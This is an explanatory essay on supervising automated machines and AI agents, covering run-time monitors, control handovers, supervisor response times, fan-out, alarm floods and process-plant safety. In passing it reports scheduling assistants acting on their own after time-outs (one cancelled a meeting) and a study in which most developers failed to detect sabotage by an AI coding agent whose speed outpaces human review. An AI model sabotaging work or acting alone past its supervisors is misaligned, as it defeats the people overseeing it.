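None of these arrangements helps if danger develops faster than a person can respond. Instead, a person can set limits beforehand for an independent monitor to enforce while the machine runs. Engineers call this run-time assurance. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches from a complicated main controller to a simple, trusted backup.

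In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle with list sorting. One program sorts quickly, but nobody has proved that it always works. Another is slow but provably correct. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items, without adding or deleting any, and then tests whether they are in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

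Checking a steering command is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. Simplex instead tests whether the machine would remain recoverable after carrying it out. If the machine might not, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise the monitor allows it, giving it what Sha calls "the benefit of doubt".

Hobbs and colleagues make this test exact with a car driving towards a wall. They distinguish two sets of states:

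- The constraint set contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall.
- The safe set contains only the states from which the car can still avoid hitting it.

A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest braking available, the car is in the safe set when *v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

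At each step, the monitor predicts where the main controller's command would take the machine. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the monitor lets the command through. If not, the backup controller applies the brakes. For example, a delivery robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 0.75 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot covers 0.15 metres between checks. At 0.95 metres from a wall, the next step would leave 0.80 metres, so the monitor lets the robot continue. At 0.80 metres, the next step would leave only 0.65, so the monitor switches to the backup controller, which stops the robot 5 centimetres from the wall.

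The calculation does not depend on how the main controller works. The main controller can therefore be a neural network or a person, and engineers can replace it without repeating the proof, as long as the sensors and the model of the brakes are accurate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup only needs to maintain or recover safety, so it does not have to do the main controller's job. Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747 and is far simpler than the normal flight software. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

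The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works this way, with the pilot as the main controller. Its developers ranked "do no harm" as the first requirement, "do not interfere" as the second and "prevent collisions" as the third. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off, which would leave them without its protection. To find out what counted as a false pull-up, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

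A monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. One cause of unnecessary interventions, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), is a restrictive estimate of which states are recoverable, which makes the switching rule too conservative. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to pass some information from the safe controller to the complex one so that the complex one triggers fewer unnecessary switches. Bad data can make an intervention dangerous rather than just unnecessary. If the F-16's navigation unit failed, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so separate checks have to detect such failures and keep the system from acting.

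In this arrangement, the monitor acts by default without requiring a person's input first, though a person may be needed afterwards. Some systems return control to the main controller as soon as the machine is back in the safe set, but this can make them switch rapidly back and forth. Others latch, so the backup keeps control until some condition is met, such as an operator examining the problem and releasing it. That operator is in the loop for the restart. A designer who also wants a supervisor on the loop has to add an override.

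### Handing over control

When control passes between a machine and a person, both might act or neither might. A sensible rule is that the machine keeps control until the person accepts it. The machine therefore needs one signal that its request has arrived and another that the person has taken over, such as a button press or hands on a steering wheel. Scerri and colleagues note that a program that hands over a decision by email may not know whether the recipient has read the message.

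A person who accepts control may not be ready to use it. Zilberstein cites research showing that drivers who do not scan a bend about five to eight seconds before they reach it fail to slow down enough. A driver who presses "accept" one second before the bend is therefore in control but unprepared. The machine should request the handover early and avoid handing over in dense traffic or where a pedestrian may suddenly appear. Zilberstein lists measuring a person's engagement and handling failed transitions among the field's central problems.

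If nobody responds, the simplest rules are to wait indefinitely or to act after a time-out. The researchers tried both with the Friday assistants. At first the Fridays waited, and people sat in meeting rooms waiting for colleagues whose assistants had not yet received an answer. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which a Friday would decide by itself. When the limit expired, one Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

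Scerri and colleagues replaced these rules with what they call transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps. A Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to buy time, ask again and only then decide. They choose between strategies by expected utility, the average value of the result. For "ask, wait until time *T*, then decide", this is, in slightly simplified form:

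EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the probability that no answer has come by *T*. *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the expected quality of the human's decision and the machine's, and *W*(*t*) is the loss from waiting until *t*.

Suppose the user answers at a constant rate *r*, so the chance of an answer in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the machine has waited. Setting the derivative to zero then gives *W*′(*T*) = *r*(*Q*ₕ − *Q*ₐ). The machine should stop waiting when the loss from another minute exceeds the chance of an answer in that minute multiplied by how much better the answer would be. If *r* is 0.1 a minute and the human's decision is worth 80 points more than the machine's, another minute of waiting gains an average of 8 points. If waiting loses *t* points a minute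 after *t* minutes, the machine should decide for itself after 8 minutes.

The formula accounts for the growing harm from delay, which waiting indefinitely ignores, and for how bad the machine's own decision may be, which a fixed five-minute limit ignores. The group used assistants with the new method for over six months, and Scerri and colleagues judged the assistants' decisions about when to hand over control consistently sensible. Some users still wanted firmer control, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions.

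### Planning for late and mistaken answers

A delay can harm a robot more than it harms a meeting, so Zilberstein wants the machine to plan for the person's likely behaviour. People need time to switch tasks, and more time when they are tired. They also make mistakes and improve with practice. To count as "strong", the machine must stay in a safe state under a realistic model of this behaviour.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. One of the model's assumptions is that somebody will eventually respond. If a parked robot has 200 watt-hours left in its battery and its radio and sensors use 10 watts, it can wait 20 hours. The guarantee is strong if help always comes within that time, but weak if the control room closes for the weekend.

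Zilberstein proposes that the planner put safety ahead of reaching the goal efficiently. In a complicated environment, the machine has to start moving before it has a complete plan. Zilberstein hopes that a fairly small partial plan can cover every safety problem that might arise, even if it does not yet show how to finish the task. The machine can also take "idle actions", which only give the person more time.

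More controversially, a strong system may override a person's command if it would lead to a dead end, where even human help could no longer rescue the task. This conflicts with the idea that the supervisor has final authority. The F-16 system is a compromise. Its monitor corrects the pilot's dangerous commands, but the pilot can interrupt the correction or switch the monitor off. This protects an unconscious pilot and leaves a conscious one in charge, but it does not protect against a conscious pilot who is mistaken.

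### Safe states and lost links

A machine that gets no answer from its operator, or loses contact, needs a safe state in which it can remain. A warehouse robot can stand still with its brakes on. Hobbs and colleagues give the usual options for other machines: ground vehicles and aircraft that can take off vertically may come to rest in a safe place, fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. Circling uses fuel, so the aircraft can do it only for a limited time and also needs a plan for landing. A ground robot needs a suitable place to stop, because standing still on a level crossing is dangerous.

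A lost link is harder to handle than an unanswered request because nobody can send a correction. The designer has to choose the machine's response in advance, and the supervisor has to know it to predict where the machine will be. To detect the loss, the machine and the control room can exchange a short "heartbeat" signal at regular intervals. A machine that halts after one missed heartbeat will stop at every brief gap in coverage, while one that waits a minute before responding will run for that minute with nobody on the loop. When contact returns, the machine should discard delayed commands, because an instruction to go may have become dangerous since it was sent.

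### A delivery robot, state by state

An imaginary pavement robot that carries lunches across a town can combine all of these arrangements. It exchanges a heartbeat with the control room every second and treats the link as lost after three are missing. An independent monitor applies the braking rule at all times. The robot is always in one of six states:

| State | What the robot does | How it can leave without a person | How a person can make it leave |
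|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Drives along the pavement | To Announce at a road; to Ask if the way ahead is blocked or unclear; to Stop if the link is lost | To Stop |
| Announce | Halts at the kerb and reports that it will cross | To Wait when the supervisor's screen confirms the message; to Stop if there is no confirmation in 3 seconds | To Stop |
| Wait | Counts down 10 seconds | To Act when the countdown ends and the road is clear; to Stop if the link is lost | To Ask, by a veto |
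| Act | Crosses the road | To Run at the far kerb, or to Stop there if the link is lost | To Stop, but only at the far kerb |
| Ask | Stands still and requests an instruction | To Stop after 2 minutes or if the link is lost | To Run, by an instruction |
| Stop | Locks its wheels at the edge of the pavement, flashes a light and calls a second supervisor | It cannot | To Run, by a release |

On a normal trip the robot reaches a road 12 metres wide, halts and announces that it will cross. The screen confirms the message automatically. The supervisor is watching another robot and does nothing during the 10-second countdown, so the robot crosses in 8 seconds and drives on. The supervisor is on the loop until the countdown ends. After that they can no longer prevent the crossing, although the monitor can still brake for a car. A designer could let the supervisor halt the robot in the middle of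 the road, but a mistaken press would then leave it standing in traffic.

The next day, six seconds into the countdown, the supervisor sees an ambulance approaching and presses "veto". The robot moves to Ask and stays at the kerb until the supervisor sends an instruction, so the veto has moved the supervisor from on the loop to in the loop. Once the ambulance has passed, the supervisor tells the robot to continue, and it announces the crossing again.

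Later the robot finds scaffolding across the pavement and cannot tell whether it may go round by the road. It asks the supervisor, who is on the telephone. After two minutes without an answer, it moves to Stop and calls a second supervisor, who looks through its cameras seven minutes later and sends it down another street. The lunch arrives at least nine minutes late. Under the Fridays' rule of acting after a time-out, the robot would have gone into the road on its own judgement.

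On the last trip, the link fails during a crossing. The final heartbeat arrives 2 seconds after the robot leaves the kerb, and by 5 seconds the next three have failed to arrive. The robot has covered 7.5 metres and has 4.5 left. Stopping at once would strand it in the road, so it continues for 3 more seconds and stops on the far pavement. The control room has also stopped receiving heartbeats and alerts the supervisor. When the link returns a minute later, the robot stays where it is until the supervisor has checked the cameras and released it.

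The person is therefore in the loop whenever the robot is in Ask or Stop, because it cannot start driving again without them. The confirmation that starts the countdown does not put anyone in the loop, since the screen sends it automatically. If the supervisor had to click "seen" to send it, the robot could no longer cross any road without a person, and management by exception would become management by consent.

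## How much time does the supervisor have, and how many machines can one person watch?

The delivery robot's supervisor had 10 seconds to veto a crossing. In that time they had to notice that something was wrong, understand it, decide what to do and press a button, and the robot then had to respond. For supervision to work, these stages must together fit between the first visible sign of trouble and the moment when the harm becomes irreversible:

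*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(respond) ≤ *t*(available)

*Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026), a paper on automatic control in mobile networks, calls the available time the "intervention window". It opens when a disturbance becomes detectable and closes when a correction can no longer prevent or materially reduce the damage.

### Thirteen seconds of work in a ten-second window

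Suppose the robot announces a crossing but has failed to detect an approaching cyclist. The supervisor, who is watching another robot, takes 4 seconds to notice the announcement, 5 to find the right camera and understand the scene, 3 to decide and 1 to press "veto". That takes 13 seconds, even if the robot responds instantly. By then the robot has been off the kerb for 3 seconds, and a stop command will take effect only when it reaches the far side. The supervisor is nominally on the loop, with a display, a button and the authority to use it, but is effectively out of the loop because the veto comes too late to prevent the crossing.

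A chime that cut the time to notice the announcement from 4 seconds to 1 would bring the total to 10 seconds, leaving no margin in the 10-second countdown. Including live video of the road in the announcement might also cut the time to understand it from 5 seconds to 2, for a total of 7. The designer could instead double the countdown, but that would add 10 seconds at every road.

How much time the supervisor has sometimes depends on how long the machine's information stays valid. In the simulation in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), drones and ground robots detect an intruder, and a supervisor must authorise the response. Authorisations given within 10 seconds of the first confirmed threat worked in every run, while those given after 20 seconds never did. The camera could reconfirm the intruder for only about 8.5 seconds, and the record of the threat later expired. Keeping the record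 longer would give the supervisor more time to think, but would also make the machines more likely to act on outdated evidence.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews research on people who supervise several remote machines. It reports that the time available is one of the strongest predictors of how well they take over, often stronger than experience.

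### When the times vary

No supervisor takes exactly 13 seconds every time, so the useful quantity is the probability that the time required is no longer than the time available. If the two are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), with means *μ*ᵣ and *μ*ₐ and standard deviations *σ*ᵣ and *σ*ₐ, then:

P(in time) = Φ[(*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵣ) / √(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵣ²)]

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If the supervisor needs 13 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3, a fixed 10-second window gives them a 16 percent chance of acting in time. A 13-second window raises the chance only to 50 percent, because the supervisor is slower than average half the time. A 16-second window raises it to 84 percent. If the window varies around an average of 16 seconds with a standard deviation of 4, the chance falls to 73 percent.

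Nuclear engineers use this approach to estimate how often control-room crews fail. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) method in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. According to NRC slides, analysts calculate the probability of running out of time from the two distributions. They calculate the probability of a cognitive error separately, then combine the two probabilities. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that a single figure for the time required, whether an average or a 95th percentile, can hide the risk from differences among crews and plant conditions.

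### The chance that supervision prevents a harm

A supervisor can fail by never noticing the problem, by acting too late or by doing the wrong thing. The chance of avoiding all three failures is:

P(harm prevented) = P(notice) × P(in time, given notice) × P(right action, given both)

With values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.648, so the supervisor prevents about 65 of every 100 machine errors that would otherwise cause harm. Improving the weakest factor helps most. A supervisor who always acted in time would prevent 81, while one who noticed every error but was no faster would prevent 72.

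A second supervisor with the same abilities would reduce the remaining harms from 35 to about 12, but only if the two failed independently, which they would not do if both relied on the same frozen display. The formula also leaves out harm that supervisors cause by intervening when the machine was right.

The real values can be far lower than 0.9. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 software developers working with AI coding agents, in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage by an agent. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

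### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without performance falling. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive it from neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore its performance. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort" because most of the interaction is thinking, which is hard to time.

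Each robot alternates between running alone for NT and needing the person for IT, so it takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time. The fan-out is the number of such fractions that fit into the whole:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If a robot can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 5. While one robot runs alone, the person spends 15 seconds on each of the other four, then returns to the first as it needs attention again.

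This schedule has no slack. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that it assumes requests arrive one at a time and get an immediate answer, that the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs attention, and that the operator always attends to the right vehicle. The robots must also be identical and independent of one another. Because these assumptions fail in practice, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time (WT):

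FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Adding 15 seconds of waiting reduces the fan-out in the example from 5 to 3. A machine may wait because the person is busy with another, or because the person has lost situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening) and doesn't realise that the machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

### When several machines need help at once

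Suppose a downpour blinds all five robots at the same moment. The person helps them in turn, so the waits are 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds. Robots that stand still while they wait lose only time. But if the last robot keeps moving and is 10 seconds from a collision, the person reaches it 50 seconds too late. Fan-out therefore measures how many machines a person can keep productive, which may be more than that person can keep safe.

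Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that operators also left vehicles waiting longer when they were busier, and that a simulation predicted performance better once it included this effect. A waiting time measured with three machines is therefore too short for a calculation about six. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the example, three robots would occupy the person 60 percent of the time, and five would occupy them completely.

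A low average workload can hide periods when several machines need the supervisor at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from measurements of a single robot that ten robots learning to handle objects would take up between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of one operator's time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages set no upper limit on how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be.

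Queues for staff help can even cancel the benefit of having robots. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates robots that need staff to load, receive, rescue and clean them. On a standardised daily scale, this support took about 29 minutes with one robot and 96 to 100 minutes with four. Every simulated robot fleet made more late deliveries than human porters alone, mainly because the robots needed support and had to queue for it.

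Software agents can sometimes make better use of a wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person. An agent waiting for an answer can continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The agent can also search for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it succeeds. Waiting then causes little delay until the agent runs out of other work.

### How the predictions fared

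In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots searching mazes. They gave each participant 18 robots and measured fan-out as the average number active. In mazes with 35 percent obstacles, fan-out was 1.46 for robots that stopped at any obstacle, 2.94 for robots that bounced off and 5.11 for robots that planned a way around. With 22 percent obstacles, fan-out for the planning robots was 9.09. The interaction effort they calculated from these results was roughly the same for all three types, as expected, because all three had the same controls.

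The test also showed that Olsen and Wood's earlier measurements of neglect time were consistently too high. They had set a robot off alone and timed it until it stopped making progress, but real users redirected robots before they got stuck, and gave them short, safe goals because they didn't trust them with long ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to "activity time", which ends when the robot stops making progress or gets a new command.

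Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, so a person could not keep even one of them moving all the time.

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured how people performed with one robot and used the results to predict how 24 other people would perform with three. The predictions were close in simple environments. In complex ones, some teams finished much sooner than predicted, because their operators stationed robots in different areas and ignored any robot with no goal nearby. The predictions were too pessimistic because the model treated the robots as independent, although one could substitute for another.

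Cummings and Mitchell's experiment is closer to on-the-loop control. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission, with one of four kinds of computer support. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Across the experiment, waits due to lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, and waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier missions into the fan-out formula, estimated capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent. It fell by 36 percent even with the veto arrangement, which had largely removed the need to queue.

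Operators did worst when the computer highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Every operator had four drones, so the experiment showed how waiting changes the estimate but didn't test how people would cope with more drones.

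Twenty years of such work suggest that models overestimate how many robots one person can supervise. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common models both predicted more robots than people managed. It divides neglect time into how long a robot can actually run unaided and how long the person thinks it can. The actual time sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the less accurate the person's estimate, the further fan-out falls below that limit. This explains what Olsen and Wood saw in their mazes, since making a robot more capable doesn't help much if its supervisor keeps checking on it.

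#### A hundred robots and one commander

One person can supervise many more machines by commanding them in groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" after a US military research exercise in which one commander deployed a swarm of ground robots and drones in a mock town. The commander launched prepared plans and gave orders such as "survey this building", and software could choose which robots to send. Adams told Oregon State University that this was like a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments. An algorithm estimated workload, mainly from wearable sensors, and classified the commanders as overloaded in 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates.

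However, there were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. Other people changed batteries and revived drones that the exercise had "neutralised". The result shows that one person can direct a hundred robots through a mission, but not that they would notice one robot about to do harm. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports experiments in which group commands let a person handle more machines but reduced that person's ability to observe and direct each one.

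A swarm can also benefit from neglect. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* describes cases in which a swarm reaches a new goal sooner if the operator waits before redirecting it.

Long and colleagues found a similar gap between keeping up and being in control among software developers. Eight of the 14 experienced developers they interviewed usually ran three coding agents at once. In a separate experiment with 16 developers, a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention raised the rate of completed tasks by 63 percent and let developers supervise about one more agent at peak. It did not significantly improve their sense of control or how successful they felt at redirecting the agents.

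### Why most alarms are false

An obvious remedy is an automatic alarm, so that the supervisor looks only when something is wrong. The difficulty is that faults are rare. Suppose a machine makes one faulty decision in 1,000, and the alarm detects 95 percent of faults but also goes off for 2 percent of sound decisions. In 100,000 decisions:

- 100 are faulty, and the alarm catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are sound, and the alarm goes off for 1,998 of them.

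The supervisor gets 2,093 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 1 in 22. More than 95 percent of the alarms are false even though the "false alarm rate" is 2 percent, because that rate is the share of cases without a real problem that set off an alarm.

Better detection hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. Even if the alarm caught every fault, only 1 alarm in 21 would be real. Cutting false alarms to 0.2 percent of sound decisions would raise the share to nearly 1 in 3. But designers often reduce false alarms by making the alarm less sensitive, which makes it miss more faults.

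False alarms also reduce fan-out. If the machine makes one decision a second, it raises an alarm about every 48 seconds. If each check takes 15 seconds, one machine takes up 31 percent of the supervisor's time, and three would take up almost all of it. The supervisor spends about five and a half minutes on checks for each real fault, and may reasonably start to dismiss alarms after a glance. The alarm then makes the supervisor more likely to notice a fault but less likely to respond correctly. Process plants have long had this problem, and have standards for how many alarms an operator should receive.

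### The argument from speed

If people need a roughly fixed time to respond, faster operations should gradually remove them from the loop. In a hypothetical missile defence, a radar first detects an attacking missile 150 kilometres away, and an interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it. A hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, arrives in 100 seconds at 1.5 kilometres a second. That leaves 70 seconds for a decision, so the designer can require an officer's approval.

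A missile travelling at 3 kilometres a second leaves the officer 20 seconds to decide. An officer who needs 13 seconds on average will sometimes be late, and if the system needs approval to fire, a late answer lets the missile through. The designer therefore has the system fire unless the officer vetoes it, which moves the officer from in the loop to on the loop. At 4.5 kilometres a second, the officer has about 3 seconds, which is too short to decide on a veto, so the officer is out of the loop even if the console still has a veto button.

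Cowen and Williams (2021) consider this progression in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-affiliated institute. They expect the time for a decision to approach zero when forces launch hypersonic weapons or defend against them, and suggest that on-the-loop control may be a precautionary step between in-the-loop control and full autonomy. They don't welcome full autonomy, because they fear "brittle" automation that fails suddenly and sets off further failures. They favour requiring an operator's consent except when there is almost no time to decide.

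One of their proposals is to make trouble visible sooner. They imagine an unmanned boat that runs its engine harder to hold its position because seaweed has fouled the propeller. If the boat reports only that it is in position, its operator learns of the problem when the engine reaches its limit. If it also reports how fast the engine's effort is rising, the operator learns of the problem long before that and has more time to act, even though the failure comes no later.

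Software agents also put supervisors under time pressure. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an adult reads about 5. Reading everything one agent writes would take six to nine people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed, long before any particular failure. Unlike a missile crew under attack, though, an agent's owner largely controls the speed. A company can let an agent draft at full speed but hold every payment or deletion for an hour.

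The main reply to the argument from speed is that people can keep control by making their decisions earlier. A commander may have hours to decide where a defence system operates, what it may fire at and when it must be switched off, even if each engagement lasts seconds. These decisions are advance limits, as described earlier, rather than on-the-loop control. Cowen and Williams, however, define on-the-loop control as "giving user control only over autonomy planning".

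Limits set in advance apply however fast the machine acts, but they cover only situations the planners foresaw. For example, a commander might restrict an air-defense battery to one sector for one night. If a damaged airliner strays into that sector, the plan may contain no rule for airliners, and nobody will have time to add one.

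## How is it done in process plants and factories?

A refinery can have more than a thousand control loops and only a handful of operators on shift. The operators can supervise this many because most controllers run unaided for long periods, unlike the robots in the fan-out experiments, which needed regular attention. Alarms direct the operators to the controllers that have problems, and a separate safety system shuts equipment down whether or not anyone has responded.

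### From the valve to the control room

At the lowest layer, each controller holds one temperature, pressure, level or flow near a target, the set point. Most use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which calculates the output *u* to a valve or heater from the error *e*, the gap between the set point and the measurement:

*u*(*t*) = *K*₁*e*(*t*) + *K*₂∫₀ᵗ *e*(*s*) d*s* + *K*₃ d*e*/d*t*

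When a steam-heated vessel is 2 degrees too cold, the controller's proportional term opens the steam valve by an amount proportional to the error. If that leaves the vessel half a degree short, the integral term keeps growing and opens the valve further until the gap closes. The derivative term partly closes the valve when the temperature is rising fast, which limits overshoot. Engineers choose the three constants when they tune the loop, and after that the operator only has to supply the set point.

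In a distributed control system (DCS), computers around the plant each run a group of these loops and send the readings to a control room, where operators change set points and respond to alarms. Pipelines and water networks, whose equipment may be hundreds of kilometres apart, use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems. Controllers at each pumping station run the local loops, while a central station collects readings and sends occasional commands. If the long-distance link fails, the local controllers normally keep using their last set points, so the process continues but the central operators are no longer on the loop.

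Many plants also have advanced process control (APC), software that uses a model of the process to adjust several set points together. APC adds another loop to the nested loops described earlier.

A safety instrumented system is deliberately separate from all this. It has its own sensors and logic, and usually its own valves. It shuts down, or "trips", equipment when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Unlike the independent monitors described earlier, it normally stops the process instead of handing it to a backup controller.

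Because nobody confirms a trip, designers have to guard against false trips as well as missed ones. They commonly install three sensors and have the system trip when any two detect danger. Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of missing a real danger and a 1 percent chance of reporting a false one. If any single sensor could trip the system, the chance of a false trip would be about 3 percent. With two-out-of-three voting, it is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent, and the chance of missing a real danger is the same. These figures assume that the sensors fail independently.

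Operators can usually trigger a trip themselves but cannot cancel one while the danger persists. Their role therefore differs from layer to layer. It also changes when they switch a controller from automatic to manual, for example while a technician repairs its sensor.

| Part of the plant | What happens if the operator does nothing | Operator's position |
|---|---|---|
| Controller in automatic | It keeps the measurement near the set point | On the loop |
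| Controller in manual | The valve stays where the operator left it | In the loop |
| Safety system, during a trip | It shuts the equipment down | Out of the loop |
| Safety system, after a trip | The equipment stays shut down until someone resets it | In the loop |

One operator can occupy all three positions in a morning, watching 200 control loops run in automatic and moving one valve by hand when a compressor trips.

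### How alarms work

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on industry standards to define an alarm as a signal of "a problem requiring operator action". A message that a pump has started on schedule is not an alarm, because the operator does not need to act on it.

Alarms are a form of escalation, but unlike the delivery robot, the process does not wait for an answer. Suppose the owner of the water tank adds a second gauge that sounds an alarm at 3.2 metres, and a safety system with its own gauges that shuts off the inlet at 3.8. If the controller's gauge sticks with the valve open, the water rises from 3.2 to 3.8 metres in 150 seconds. An operator who closes the valve within that time avoids a shutdown. Otherwise the safety system shuts off the inlet with 20 centimetres to spare. If the operator misses the alarm, the owner loses some production, but the tank floods only if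 the safety system fails too.

Operators can respond to only a limited number of alarms. *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, a guide published by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body based in Britain. The American standard is ISA-18.2 and the international one is IEC 62682. According to Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, all three put the long-term maximum at 12 new alarms an hour, or one every five minutes. The magazine adds that such targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the publications, so they are not measured limits of human ability.

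ABB, a maker of control systems, lists stricter EEMUA figures: fewer than one alarm in ten minutes during steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, a competitor, gives typical targets from the same guide, along with the levels at which a plant should take action:

| Measure, for each operator | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms a day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
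| Average alarms an hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. In IChemE's example, a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target of 1 percent of time in flood allows about 14 minutes a day.

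### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, around 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK safety regulator, investigated the accident in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The report's summary lists among the causes a control valve that was shut when the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering a distillation column but could not leave. The column filled, and the excess went through its relief valves into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke under the load of liquid.

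The control-room screens had no proper overview of the process, which might have shown that more was entering the column than leaving it. HSE also found that the operators had too many alarms to respond effectively, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. According to the full investigation report, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

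That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds. Even if the operators had shared them equally, each would have had 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. At that rate an operator can silence alarms but not investigate them, and can easily miss the important one. EEMUA published the first edition of its guide five years later.

Plants also need to measure alarm floods, because a daily average would not reveal such an emergency. An operator who received all 275 alarms in 11 minutes and none for the rest of the day would still be under the daily target of 288.

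Plants can often remove many alarms. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026) describes how the company operating the Petromidia refinery did this with Emerson's software. The lower count alone does not show whether operators respond better to the remaining alarms. Deleting alarms that require no action helps operators. Moving the limits so that alarms sound later also lowers the count, but it leaves operators less time to respond.

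### The first half hour of a nuclear accident

The Milford Haven staff had about five hours but did not find the shut valve. Time is of limited use to operators who misunderstand the situation, which they are most likely to do at the start. Nuclear regulators therefore want automatic systems alone to manage the beginning of an accident.

In Britain's nuclear industry, the rule is that "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes" after a safety system starts. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that the safety system should start automatically for a fault that develops within about half an hour. The system also needs enough capacity to work unaided for that time, for example enough cooling water that nobody has to start another supply.

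The rule is based on the assumption that operators are most likely to make mistakes right after an accident begins, when they are stressed and face many alarms at once. ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would differ for every plant and event. The rule is meant to make designers provide safety systems large enough that operators do not need to act early.

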